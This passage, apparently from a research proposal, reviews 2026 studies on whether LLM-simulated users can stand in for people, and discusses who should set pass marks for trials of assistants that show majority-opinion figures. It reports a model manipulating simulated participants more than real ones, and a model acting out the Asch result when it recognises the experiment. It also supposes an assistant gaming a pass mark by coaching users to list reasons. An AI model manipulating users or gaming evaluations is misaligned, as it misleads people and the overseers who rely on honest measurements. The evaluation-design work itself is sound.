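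Simulated users have done badly on tasks closer to the proposed trial. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used open models with up to 72 billion parameters to repeat an experiment in which people read the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulated users in the main comparison were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the AI. They were also off by 8.3 points on how much reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics, while assuming no differences would have given an error of only 4.6 points. An error of eight points would be large enough to hide the 3.8-point difference between two ways of showing a figure.

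Models may also recognize a famous experiment and act out its result. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested three models in a version of Asch's line experiment, with scripted AI agents as the other participants. When the instructions described a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority. When the instructions named the Asch experiment, it followed the majority 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct answer. The other two models almost never conformed under either set of instructions. A developer could therefore get very different levels of conformity by choosing the model and the wording.

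Models also agree only slightly with people about which arguments are convincing. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their minds. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, judged whether each reply had changed the poster's mind. Their agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. This matters for the arms with reasons, because an argument that would change a real person's mind might not persuade a simulated user.

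Even a simulation with the right average may be of little use. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studied models that imitate specific people using hundreds of their survey answers. These "digital twins" could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged but remove any information about who moved. The proposed trial needs that information because it tests whether people in the minority respond differently and whether those who moved also stopped weighing reasons.

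Simulated users also represent some groups worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that simulated survey respondents showed differences between groups that don't exist among real people.

Simulated users are still useful for checking the assistant's behavior before the trial. Researchers could run a few thousand simulated conversations to see whether the assistant discloses majority views in the reasons-only arm or fails to name the reference population. The rates of these errors may differ in real conversations, though. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

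### Who sets the pass mark

A trial can measure how far a figure moves people, but someone still has to decide how much movement is too much. Setting a maximum shift per ten points of displayed share would mean assuming an answer to the disputed question of how much evidence a majority provides. Suppose a user starts at even odds and the figure comes from 100 people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1. For every ten points that the majority exceeds 50%, the user should move by about nine points if each person has a 55% chance of being right, but by about two if that chance is 51%.

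A pass mark is easier to defend if it concerns how people judge. For example, it could require that showing the figure not make people much less sensitive to morally relevant facts, with the limit set at a loss of three points on the 100-point scale. If sensitivity scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 860 people per arm would give the test 80% power to show that an assistant which causes no loss stays within that limit. People could accept this standard whether they think majorities are good evidence or worthless. It wouldn't catch every problem, since a user can be alert to the facts of a case and still give a percentage too much weight. Reports should therefore show the other outcomes beside it, without combining them into one score.

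Developers have the models, the money and the users, so they will probably run many of these tests themselves, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues published their methods in detail, which lets others check them. But a company that wants to show opinion figures has an interest in the result, and it could choose dilemmas on which people are hard to sway, or set the limit at three points after seeing its assistant score two. An outside body should choose the dilemmas, the reference populations and the limit before the trial starts, and the developer should supply only the assistant.

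Users should have some say as well. After the trial, participants could see how the figure affected people in their arm and say whether they would want an assistant to show it. Their answers would be more informative than ordinary ratings, because people are bad at noticing this kind of influence on themselves.

A pass mark also gives developers a target to train towards. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using DeliberationBench this way, partly because an assistant could match its results by quite different means. The same would happen here if an assistant learned to coach users into listing more reasons, which would raise their scores even if they had not thought about those reasons. Keeping some of the dilemmas and altered cases secret would make this harder.
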